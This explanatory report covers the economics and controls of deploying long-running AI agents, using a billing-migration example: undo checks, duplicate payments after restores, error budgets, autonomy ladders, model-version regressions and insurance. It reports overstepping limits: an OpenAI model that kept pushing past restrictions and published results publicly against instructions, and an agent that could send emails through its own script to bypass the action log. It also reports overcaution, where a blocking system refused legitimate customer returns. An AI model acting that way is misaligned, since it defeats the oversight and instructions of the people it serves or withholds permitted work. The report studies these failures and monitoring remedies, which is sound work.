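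The earlier advice to hand a billing migration to a person after one rejected attempt still holds, despite the gain from retrying. STRATUS has automated checks that quickly show whether a repair worked, while a rejected migration takes another 1.6 hours of review. Wrong invoices also may not trigger an alert, so STRATUS's score wouldn't reflect them. The billing company would need its own measure, such as the number of customers whose next invoice differs from their contract.

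*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a way to undo each change before the agent makes it. People first write down which tools can reverse or compensate for which others, and give each pairing a score. The system combines these pairings into an undo sequence, which gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. It blocks the action if it finds no sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80 out of 1.

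The researchers tested six models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline, shop and telecom company. POLAR raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, but the strongest models often did worse. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks. POLAR blocked 150 of this model's attempts to process product returns, although customers can legitimately request returns.

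POLAR's gains may not come from finding ways to undo actions. In a separate airline test, a version that had almost no undo sequences available, and so blocked nearly every change, raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues note that they measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

A company should therefore not block every action that it can't undo. The billing agent has to email customers about their new prices, so it is better to hold the emails for approval than to block them.

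*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud and AI systems, found that evidence for agent reliability practices, including rollback, comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. It identified only one study of agent applications in production.

### Why a restored agent may act twice

Restoring an agent can also cause new damage. Suppose the billing agent refunds a customer $500 and then crashes. The software returns it to a checkpoint from before the refund. The agent no longer has any record of the refund, so it sends another.

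Payment services usually prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique reference attached to each request. If a program sends the same key twice, the service pays only once. This works for ordinary software because the program saves the request and sends it again unchanged. But when an agent is restored, its model writes the request again, often with a different key, so the service treats it as a new payment.

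*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the problem with a simulated bank. An agent restored after a transfer paid twice in all 10 trials, while an agent that was not restored never paid twice. The test used one model, and the researchers arranged the interruption to come after the payment. It shows that a duplicate is very likely in that situation, but does not measure how often the situation arises in practice.

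They also found user reports or official warnings of such problems, including repeated emails and charges, for all 12 agent frameworks they looked at. Developers may have fixed some of these problems since. A restored agent may still hold a one-time approval that it has already used, so the approval service should keep its own list of used approvals.

### Recording actions that have already taken effect

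The company can prevent many duplicates by having ordinary software, not the model, create the reference. If the software builds it from fixed facts, such as the customer number, the invoice number and the word "refund", the restored agent's request will get the same reference as the original.

The company also needs a log of the agent's external actions that survives a restore. The software records each payment or email before sending it and adds the result afterwards. Zheng and colleagues propose comparing every request from a restored agent with such a log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the system returns the recorded response instead of repeating the action. If it differs in substance, for example by naming another recipient, the system blocks it, shows the earlier entry and requires an explicit new branch of the run.

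The researchers haven't built this system yet, and it would rely on a language model, which could make mistakes, to compare the requests. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) takes a more formal approach. It defines, in a form that a computer can verify, how a system should save, interrupt and resume work, and measures five frameworks against that definition.

References and logs can still fail in several ways:

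- The software crashes after sending a payment but before recording the result. Neither repeating nor skipping the payment is safe, so the software has to ask the payment provider whether it went through.
- The restored agent calculates a different amount. A request with a known reference but a new amount should go to a person.
- A customer is owed two partial refunds on one invoice. The second looks like a duplicate, so the reference also has to identify the reason for the refund.
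- The agent sends emails through a script of its own, bypassing the log. To prevent this, the company should give the credentials for payments and email only to the software that keeps the log.

The rehearsal should also cover this. An engineer can stop the agent right after a test refund, restore it and count how many refunds the test account receives.

### What the plan is worth

The cost formula used a single average loss of $5,000 for each failed migration that review wrongly accepts. We can split that average by class. The shares and costs below are assumed for illustration.

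| What the company has to do | Share of wrongly accepted results | Cost of each | Contribution to the mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the earlier state | 80% | $250 | $200 |
| Compensate customers | 15% | $2,000 | $300 |
| Absorb irreversible damage | 5% | $90,000 | $4,500 |
| All | 100% | | $5,000 |

Irreversible damage occurs in only 5% of wrongly accepted results but accounts for 90% of the mean loss. If the company cut that share to 1% by holding irreversible actions for approval, the other 4% would cost $250 each, like the restorable results, and the mean loss would fall to $1,410.

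The next table compares this with making the other repairs cheaper. The costs are for the 8-hour migration and don't yet include the approvals.

| Change | Mean loss | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $1,029 |
| Restoring costs half as much | $4,900 | $1,022 |
| Compensating costs half as much | $4,850 | $1,018 |
| Irreversible results fall from 5% to 1% | $1,410 | $753 |

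Holding the irreversible actions for approval saves $276 per accepted result, while halving the cost of the other repairs saves only $7 to $11. The company would still save money as long as the approvals took less than about 65 minutes of an engineer's time per attempt. If they took 10 minutes, or $25, an accepted result would cost $795, and a plan that took an engineer a day to write and rehearse would pay for itself after six migrations.

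The lower loss would also leave more money for cleaning up failed runs that review catches. Before the change, the agent costs as much as a human when the average cleanup costs $247. With a mean loss of $1,410, that break-even cost rises to about $645, excluding approval costs.

These savings depend on the approver catching four out of five irreversible errors. In Anthropic's test of manual approvals, people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. At that rate, the cost per accepted result would fall only to $982, or to $1,025 including the approvals, so the company would save almost nothing. The final review misses these errors, so the approver needs different evidence. Before the agent deletes old records, for example, the approver could check that engineers have restored a sample of them from the backup.

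The 5% share is hard to measure because an irreversible loss would occur in only about one in 260 accepted migrations. A company that completed 20 migrations without such a loss would learn very little about the risk. Yet if the true share were 7.5%, the agent would cost as much as a human. The list of actions the agent can take is therefore a better basis for deciding what to hold than the company's record of past losses.

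## Deciding from production records when to extend, cut or stop autonomy

Once the agent is in service, the company collects evidence that no test on past tasks could supply, such as errors customers report and repairs it has to pay for. It can use these records to decide when to give the agent longer tasks or wider permissions, and when to withdraw them. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, use an error budget to make similar decisions.

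### An error budget for an agent

An error budget is the number of failures a service may have in a period before the team must change how it works. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out Google's example for a game service. The target is that 99.9% of requests succeed, so if a million requests arrive in four weeks, 1,000 may fail. If more than 1,000 fail, the team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service meets its target again. Changes cause roughly 70% of the outages, so the halt removes the most likely source of new ones.

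An agent can keep failing even if nobody changes anything, because every task is a new chance to fail, so the matching response is to reduce its autonomy. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose in *The CASE Framework* that an agent's autonomy grow while the budget is ample, shrink toward human review as the budget runs down, and stop growing once the budget is used up. None of their three studies tests whether this rule reduces losses.

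Suppose the billing company now uses its agent for more work of the same kind and accepts 200 results a month, each from an 8-hour task. If 7.7% are wrong, as calculated earlier, about 15 results a month will be bad. A 5% target gives an error budget of 10, which the agent would typically use up by the 20th of the month.

Telukunta and colleagues calculate the budget from the number of decisions an agent makes, but the company should use the number of results, because counting decisions would allow far too many errors here. To get 200 accepted results, the agent needs about 340 attempts of 640 actions each, or about 217,000 actions. A 99.9% target would allow about 217 bad actions, enough to spoil all 200 results.

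### Which failures count, and for how much

Every wrong result that passed review counts against the budget. If a reviewer caught a failed run, only the damage the agent did before then counts. Any action outside the agent's permissions should count even if it was harmless, because the next such action might do harm.

The company also has to check for damage to things outside the task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) followed ten models through chains of up to 20 coding requests on the same software. For every model, the most common first failure was breaking something that already worked, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures. AI models classified the failures, so the shares are approximate. An audit that checked only whether the new feature worked would have missed such failures.

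Failures with an outside cause, such as a provider outage or a brief with missing requirements, still count if they reach customers, but the company should fix the cause rather than restrict the agent. Thurgood's policy similarly lets the team continue with other work if a company-wide network problem used up the error budget.

An error count gives a wrong postal address the same weight as a deleted record, so the company also needs a budget in dollars. Ten wrong results a month at the assumed mean loss of $5,000 give a monthly budget of $50,000. One irreversible error, at $90,000, would use almost two months' budget. But 200 errors that engineers can reverse for $250 each would cost exactly $50,000. With only a dollar budget, every result could therefore be wrong without the company overspending. The company should act when either budget runs out.

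### What to do as the budget runs out

The company can decide before the end of the month by checking the burn rate, which Real Python's *error budget* defines as the speed at which a team uses its budget. A rate of 1 uses up the budget exactly at the end of the period, and the billing agent's rate is about 1.5.

Google responds in steps rather than with a single cutoff. Google Cloud describes automatic alerts when the target is at risk, then a request for the developers' help, and blocked releases only if the budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. Another Google Cloud post (2018) describes a release freeze as a possible last resort. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, likewise advises companies to slow down agents that reach spending limits, or to require approvals, instead of shutting them off.

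For the billing agent, the steps could be:

| What the records show | Response |
|---|---|
| Half of either budget spent in the first ten days | An engineer looks for a common cause |
| One cause accounts for more than 20% of either budget | Investigate it and stop the tasks it affects |
| Either budget spent | Reduce the agent's permissions and task length |
| An irreversible error, or an action outside permissions | Stop the agent and revoke its write access |

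Thurgood's policy also uses the 20% threshold, for incidents that require a written investigation.

Exceeding the monthly budget of 10 errors is a good reason to limit losses but weak evidence that the agent has got worse. An agent with a true error rate of 5% would exceed the budget in about 42% of months. To stay within it in 95% of months, the agent would need a true rate of about 3%.

Reviewers' time can run out before either budget does. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats autonomy as a privilege limited by money, risk and human attention. The 340 attempts a month take about 540 hours of final review, the work of more than three full-time engineers. If one of those engineers leaves, the company should give the agent fewer tasks, even if it has made few errors.

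### How late a decline shows up

To know the true error rate, the company has to audit accepted results, examining them more thoroughly than the final review that let them through. The number of audits depends on how far the true rate *p₁* is from the target *p₀*:

n = ((1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

This formula gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when the agent meets the target and an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate. With a target of 5%, the results are:

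| True share of wrong results | Audits needed | Time if the company audits all 200 a month | Time if it audits 50 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,120 | 16 months | 5 years |
| 8% | 380 | Almost 2 months | 8 months |
| 10% | 150 | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| 15% | 45 | 1 week | 4 weeks |

A sudden collapse shows up within weeks, but a slow decline can go undetected for months. If the true error rate is 8%, the company will have accepted about 30 wrong results by the time it has audited 380. That is 11 or 12 more than its target allows, and these extra errors cost about $57,000.

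Auditing everything would cost more than the agent saves. If an audit costs $240, the same as a final review, 200 audits a month cost $48,000, while the agent saves about $34,000 compared with human labour. Fifty audits cost $12,000. A sequential test, which weighs the evidence after every audit and stops when it is strong enough, would need about 240 audits on average to detect a rate of 8%. That is a worthwhile saving, but the test would still take almost five months at 50 audits a month.

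The share of attempts that reviewers reject is a faster signal, and the company already has it. If the agent's success rate fell from 54.5% to 45%, rejections would rise from 41% to about 50% of attempts, which the company could detect after about 210 attempts, or 18 days. The share of accepted results that are wrong would also rise, from 7.7% to 10.9%, but detecting that would take about 480 audits.

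Rejections show only the failures that reviewers notice. If the reviewers' miss rate doubled to 20% while the agent stayed the same, the rejection rate would fall to 36% and the share of accepted results that were wrong would almost double, to 14%. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) therefore recommends testing reviewers with planted errors from time to time.

### A ladder of autonomy

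A ladder of autonomy sets out in advance what the agent may do at each level, so that nobody has to negotiate its limits after every good or bad month. For the billing agent it could look like this:

| Level | Longest task | Permissions | Human check during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1 hour | Read data; an engineer makes every change | None |
| Test copy | 4 hours | Edit code and a copy of the records | None |
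| Limited live access | 8 hours | Change 10 live records per human-hour | Every 2.5 human-hours |
| Full live access | 8 hours | Change 50 live records per human-hour | Every 1.3 human-hours |
| Long tasks | 16 hours | Change 50 live records per human-hour | Every 1.8 human-hours |

At every level, a person reviews the finished work and approves emails and deletions. The check intervals come from the earlier formula, applied to the case without automated tests. Long tasks require a measured 50% horizon of 20 hours, because at the present horizon of 10 hours a 16-hour job saves almost nothing.

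Most published autonomy ladders are proposals, and they move an agent up slowly and down fast. In *HAIF* (2026), an agent needs three to eight work cycles at its current level before it can move up. It moves down at once after a critical error, after two cycles in a row above the error threshold, or when there are too few people to check its work. Any team member can trigger the move down. Weber and Taneja also propose a separate ladder for each skill, with automatic moves down and a person authorising every move up.

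*Soei* (2026) requires different evidence for each level of autonomy. Before a coding agent may merge and deploy code unattended, for instance, the company needs a replayable record of the agent's work and a way to revoke the permission automatically if results get worse. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), expired evidence should not count toward a promotion, and success in a sandbox should at first lead only to small, closely monitored and preferably reversible changes in production.

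The billing company could require the following before it moves the agent up:

- A success rate measured on past tasks of the new length, with the agent's present model, prompt and tools.
- At most 8 wrong results in 150 audits at the current level, which shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%.
- No irreversible errors and no actions outside permissions during those audits.
- A rehearsed repair for every action the new permissions allow.
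- Approval from a named person who is accountable for the losses.

An agent with a true error rate of 3% would pass the audit condition about 96% of the time. The billing agent, at 7.7%, would pass only about 18% of the time, so it would probably have to improve to pass.

With 50 audits a month, the evidence takes three months to collect. If the company used HAIF's rule for moving down with a 5% threshold, an agent with a true error rate of exactly 5% would have about a 21% chance of exceeding the threshold in both months of any given pair. The company may accept such false alarms because a needless move down causes some inconvenience, while a late one results in wrong invoices. To keep the agent from moving repeatedly between levels, the company should require new evidence before moving it up again.

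When a company cuts an agent's autonomy, it also has to revoke the agent's old credentials and delete any standing approvals from its memory. *Always-On Agents* warns that a saved credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse.

At least one paper describes such a ladder in production. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works at Microsoft Azure Networking, describes agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. They have five levels of autonomy, from suggesting actions to refining their own procedures. To move up, an agent must meet thresholds for its success rate, time to repair, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and human overrides over a minimum period. If failures in one category of incident exceed a threshold, the agent moves down for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return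 to giving advice.

Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents without human help and that fewer than 5% of repairs are unnecessary. He doesn't give the thresholds, the number of incidents or how often an agent moved down, so another company can copy the structure but would have to choose its own settings.

### Changes that require new measurements

The company's records describe the agent it was running when it collected them. The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes certifying an agent's level of autonomy and requiring the developer to renew the certificate whenever the model, prompts, tools or environment change. Renewal could be faster for minor updates.

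A full repeat of the 60-task test would cost the billing company about $16,700, half of what the agent saves in a month. It should match the new measurement to the change:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Success on the saved test tasks, with both versions side by side |
| New prompt or default setting | Success on a broad sample of those tasks |
| New tool or permission | Tasks that use it, plus a rehearsal of the repair |
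| New memory store, or a new model that writes to it | Tasks that depend on facts the agent stored earlier |
| New kind of task | A new success curve, starting at the lowest level |

A new model version needs testing even if it is better on average. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 of those compared, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the ones their predecessors had solved. No single measure, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which ones they would fail.

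The effect can also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query. After a switch from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the new version got 4.8% of the previously correct judgments wrong with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Neither study tested agents on long tasks, where one new error can make a whole run fail.

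For the billing agent, an improvement from 33 to 36 successes on the 60 tasks could mean that the new version solved eight previously failed tasks but failed five that the old version had solved. The company should examine those five, because its reviewers may have learned to trust the agent on that kind of work.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, and reinstating it only after it passes validation again. A company that can keep using the old version doesn't need to suspend the agent, because it can test the new version on saved tasks and then give it a small share of live work. But if each version had to collect 150 audits from scratch, it might never gain more autonomy before its successor arrived. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* mentions one model release in February 2026 and its successor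 in April, and collecting the audits would take longer than that. Results on saved tasks therefore have to supply much of the evidence.

The same Anthropic account shows that an agent can change without a new model. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code and later reversed or fixed all of them:

- It lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster.
- It tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive.
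- It added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse.

Anthropic began investigating user reports in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual complaints, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Weeks of testing also showed no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April, nine days before the company announced compensation for its users. According to InfoQ (2026), one outside user had analysed 6,852 of her own session files and 234,760 tool calls to document the change.

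The billing company would need about 1,700 independent runs to detect a fall in success from 54.5% to 51.5%, so a customer could hardly have measured a drop that small. It is more practical to record the version and settings of every run, so that the company can check whether failures increased after a particular update. Anthropic says it will run broad tests for every change to the agent's standing instructions. It also plans to add a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the agent less capable.

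A model's behavior can change while its version number stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from one Claude model passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. This was a small manual trial, and random variation could explain the difference. Still, running a few fixed tasks every day is a cheap way to notice larger changes.

### Changes in an agent's memory

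Memory needs its own tests because it changes during normal use. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model partway through their simulation, agents that searched a store of past conversations or extracted facts lost almost nothing, but agents that kept rewriting a summary could lose a great deal. In the worst case, after one Claude Haiku model replaced another, the share of stored facts the agent kept was 64 percentage points lower than in a run without the replacement. A stronger model sometimes lost more than a weaker one.

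They also found that agents were less accurate when drafting an email that depended on a stored fact than when asked for the fact directly. The billing company should therefore test whether the agent applies a customer's special discount to an invoice, not just whether it can state the discount when asked.

Old information can cause errors even when no information is missing. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) examined 25 wrong recommendations by an agent with long-term memory and traced 16 of them to outdated preferences that the agent had not discarded.

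*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) provides a rare record of months of actual use. One coding agent worked on a single research project from January 2026, and from July the developer logged every run of the scripts that maintained its memory. Of 78,933 runs, 85 failed, 84 of them in the first three weeks. At the start of every session, ordinary software runs eleven checks, including whether the search index is current and whether every script has run. These checks prevent the memory from failing unnoticed while the agent keeps relying on it.

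The record covers one self-reported project, and it counts failures of the memory software, not the agent's mistakes. It therefore leaves out errors such as one early in the project, when the agent proposed in three consecutive sessions to build a component that already existed, even though its design documents were in the context each time.

### How OpenAI paused and restored a long-running model

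OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew a model's autonomy and later restored it. OpenAI had developed the model to work alone for very long periods and at first allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company. The model then took unwanted actions that existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it published results on a public website despite instructions to share them only on an internal channel.

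OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

1. It turned the failures it had observed into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better, since its models had been worse at this in long runs.
3. It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it, after which the user decides whether to continue.
4. It made long runs easier for users to inspect.

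OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. The company restored only limited internal access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards and was working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

This is OpenAI's own account, and the company doesn't report the number of runs or failures, or what share the safeguards caught. The replay used known failures, so it can't show how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily repeat the original action in a replay.

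A few weeks without a serious incident are reassuring only if the company would have noticed one. When OpenAI published this account, it had not yet discovered the June Medicare breach, though that breach may have involved a different model.

The billing company could follow the same order after a serious error: stop the agent, save the logs, turn each failure into a test, fix the cause and replay the failures. Even if the new safeguards caught ten out of ten replayed failures, they could still miss up to 26% of similar ones, at 95% confidence, so the agent should return with limited live access, even if it had full access before the error.

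## Deciding who pays for the errors that remain

Some wrong results will reach customers despite the checks, limits and approvals. The billing company pays for them unless a vendor or an insurer has agreed to. It therefore needs a reserve, which is money set aside for expected losses whose timing is unknown, and it needs to know which losses somebody else would cover.

### How large the reserve should be

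The company accepts 200 results a month, of which 7.7% are wrong. Now that a person approves irreversible actions, a wrong result costs $1,410 on average, so the expected loss is about $21,700 a month, or $260,000 a year.

Few months will cost close to that average. About 86% of months will have no irreversible loss and cost around $7,800, while a month with one will cost about $98,000. The reserve needs a starting balance, because if the company set aside $21,700 a month and an irreversible loss came in the first month, it would be $76,000 short.

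Irreversible losses, at $90,000 each, would occur about 1.8 times a year. If they are independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events. With an average of λ a year, the chance of exactly *k* losses is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

This gives a 16% chance of a year with no irreversible loss and about a 12% chance of a year with four or more. A reserve of about $470,000 would cover all losses, including ordinary ones, in 95% of years. The agent's cost per accepted result already includes the expected $260,000 in losses. The company could fund the other $210,000 from about three months of the agent's savings, after paying for 50 audits a month.

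The weakest input is the assumption that only 1% of wrong results are irreversible. If the person approving these actions caught 60% of irreversible errors instead of 80%, that share would double to 2% and the expected loss would rise to about $426,000 a year, nearly the whole reserve.

### When one fault hits many runs

The runs share a model, a harness and a set of instructions, so they are not really independent. A fault in any of these can cause the same error in dozens of migrations before anyone notices, and a reviewer who misses it once will probably miss it again. The faulty changes to Claude Code in early 2026 reached many users this way.

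Suppose that irreversible losses still average 1.8 a year but always come in groups of four. The expected cost stays the same, but the risk of a very bad year is much higher:

| | Independent losses | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no irreversible loss in a year | 16% | 63% |
| Chance of four or more | 12% | 37% |
| Chance of eight or more | 0.07% | 8% |
| Reserve that is enough in 95% of years | $470,000 | $810,000 |

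Grouped losses are also harder to anticipate. The company would have a 40% chance of going two years in a row without an irreversible loss, and might then wrongly conclude that its reserve was too large.

The company can make the groups smaller by introducing new model versions gradually and setting one daily limit on deletions and refunds across all runs. Separate limits for each run would not help much if 15 runs made the same mistake on the same day.

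### What the laboratories' contracts cover

Anthropic's November 2026 *Commercial Terms of Service* offer the service and its outputs "as is", with no warranty that the outputs are accurate. Customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes liability for lost profits, lost business and lost data. It agrees to defend customers against claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property, and the limits don't apply to that obligation.

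The cap is fairly high for a heavy user. If the billing company bought its computing directly from Anthropic, it would pay about $572,000 a year, so its cap would exceed its $470,000 reserve. But after one month of use the cap would be about $48,000, and a company that ran a single migration would have a cap of $141. The exclusions matter more than the cap. Deleting the only copy of a customer's records could cost $90,000, for example, and Anthropic does not pay for lost data.

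OpenAI's *Business Terms*, in an undated version that still refers to ChatGPT Team, have a similar cap and make the customer solely responsible for evaluating outputs. They are slightly more generous in that the cap does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct, and OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation. A wrong invoice would rarely fall under either provision. The customer must also cover third parties' claims against OpenAI that arise from applications the customer has built.

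Neither contract mentions task length or a success rate. The customer has the same rights whether an agent fails after five minutes or after eight hours.

A vendor that sells finished agents could accept more of the loss, but if it builds on a model under terms like these, it can't pass that loss on to the laboratory. The think tank CSIS argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that vendors' caps push the remaining risk onto the companies that deploy AI. A company with bargaining power should ask for a higher cap and a contract that lists the cost of restoring records and correcting invoices as losses the vendor will pay.

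### Paying by the result

Some vendors of customer-service agents charge for each case the agent resolves, so the vendor pays for failed attempts. In the billing example, computing costs $141 per attempt but $238 per accepted result. If a vendor charged $238 for each accepted migration, the company would pay the same on average, and the vendor would pay the extra computing cost if the agent got worse. The company would still pay about $406 for review and $108 for missed errors.

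The vendor's risk depends on the definition of a result. If the vendor earns its fee whenever a migration passes review, it also earns $238 for each faulty migration the reviewer misses. The company could instead pay only after the first invoices have gone out and matched the contracts. That gives the vendor a reason to prevent hidden errors, but withholding $238 would offset little of a $90,000 loss.

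A price per result could reflect the decay of reliability directly. Under the Weibull curve used earlier, an accepted 24-hour job costs about $1,115 in computing, 4.7 times as much as an 8-hour job for three times the work. A vendor that charged the same rate per human-hour for both would lose money on the long jobs. The company can therefore ask vendors for quotes at several task lengths. A vendor that refuses long jobs, or charges steeply for them, probably expects its agent to fail often on them.

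### What existing insurance leaves out

Most business insurance policies neither cover nor exclude AI errors explicitly. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls into this "silent" category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. A company may be covered, but it could have to argue for that coverage after a loss.

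Insurers are gaining the option to exclude such losses. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for the US market, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. One, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI applies to any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, so it would apply to the billing agent.

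This exclusion would make little difference to the billing company, because a wrong invoice causes no injury or property damage. Customers' financial losses are more likely to fall under errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. Some exclusions in this type of insurance are very broad. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes one from Hamilton Select for claims "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI, and another from Berkley that applies to AI use "by any person or entity". It adds that such broad definitions may be ambiguous, and that courts interpret ambiguity against the insurer. But according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), no leading case had yet shown how courts would read these exclusions.

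Cyber insurance has a different gap because policies usually assume an intruder, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* When a company's own agent deletes records with valid credentials, as at PocketOS, the loss may not count as a covered event. Even policies that expressly include AI may set a much lower limit for AI losses, for example $500,000 under a $5 million policy. That would be enough for the billing company in most years, so the lower limit matters less to it than whether the policy covers the agent's errors at all.

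It is unclear how many insurers will use the exclusions. CSIS cites a report by The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, but approval doesn't oblige an insurer to apply an exclusion. In July 2026, an executive at ISO's parent company, Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms. Verisk is also considering an exclusion specifically for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excludes AI.

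### Policies written for AI errors

A few insurers sell standalone cover for AI errors. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy on sale from January 2027. The policy applies when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, produces inaccurate output or drifts from its earlier behavior, among other events. Cowbell may pay to investigate the incident, correct the output and notify the people who received it. The policy may also cover money the insured business can't recover and computing charges from an agent stuck in a loop.

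These categories fit the billing agent's errors well, but they come from Cowbell's announcement, which gives no prices or limits. Coverage will depend on the policy's wording.

Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million of insurance cover per organisation, including for an agent's wrong decisions and misuse of tools. It also covers third parties' financial losses from a model's "measurable underperformance", which appears to leave out the insured company's own cost of cleaning up its records. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models.

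Such cover usually involves some inspection of the system. Armilla says each policy comes with an independent certification. CSIS reports that Munich Re itself evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance, and that Beazley's underwriters require companies to answer questions about how they govern their AI. Insurers also often run simulations to estimate a system's error rate, according to Hindustan Times. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the startup Harbor plans to go further by monitoring all of a company's agents, blocking bad actions and insuring the remaining risk.

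Simulation is the closest these policies come to pricing based on measured reliability. But none of these insurers has published a premium or limit that varies with an agent's success rate, and none ties its cover to task length. A company whose agent does one-hour jobs should ask for a lower premium than one whose agent does 16-hour jobs, and offer the agent's success curve as evidence.

### Why insurers hesitate

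Insurers price a risk from records of past losses, and they have few for AI agents. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), as summarised by CSIS, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability. It failed three because insurers cannot predict how often losses will occur, cannot cap the largest possible loss, and know much less than their customers about the systems they would insure. CSIS considers the last problem the most basic, because an insurer that cannot verify a company's controls may attract the riskiest customers, and those customers may become careless once insured.

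The billing example shows how much the missing records matter. An insurer that agreed to cover every irreversible loss after the second in a year should expect to pay out about $41,000 a year if the losses are independent, but about $100,000 if they come in groups of four. A few years of one company's records would not be enough to tell which figure is right.

Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's total losses more predictable, but not if many customers use the same model. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports the reinsurance broker's warning that a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once. An Aon executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine said that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims all stemming from one provider's error. Some insurers therefore exclude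 failures that hit many customers together, which would leave the billing company without cover when it needs the largest reserve.

The sellers of this insurance largely accept this diagnosis. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from AIUC, a company that certifies and insures agents, acknowledges that a few providers' models could cause correlated losses and that traditional actuarial methods will struggle to keep up. It still argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write it, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC and the laboratories would all benefit from a larger insurance market, so the forecast needs support from actual insurance claims.

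Testing can replace some of the missing records, mainly for common errors. In the billing example, only about one accepted result in 1,300 is irreversibly wrong. An insurer that simulated the whole process until it had 1,000 accepted results would still have a 46% chance of seeing no such error. Tests of a single model version also can't show how often future versions will introduce a shared fault.

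### Dividing the losses in the billing example

The company should pay the ordinary losses itself. They come to about $94,000 a year and are fairly predictable, so an insurer would charge at least that much, plus its own costs and profit.

Insurance makes more sense for the rare bad years. The policy for the third and later irreversible losses would reduce the required reserve from $470,000 to about $290,000. If tying up money costs the company 10% a year, that reduction saves $18,000 a year. With that saving included, the policy is worth up to about $59,000 a year, or about $150,000 if losses come in groups of four. A quote below $59,000 would therefore be a good deal whether or not losses come in such groups, provided the policy covers them.

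Before buying, the company should get written answers to four questions:

- Does the policy cover an agent that acts with valid credentials and without any attacker?
- Does it pay for the company's own repairs as well as customers' claims?
- Does it exclude faults that affect many of the provider's customers at once?
- Does the cover continue when the provider changes the model?

If a shared fault is excluded, the company should keep the larger $810,000 reserve even with the policy in place.
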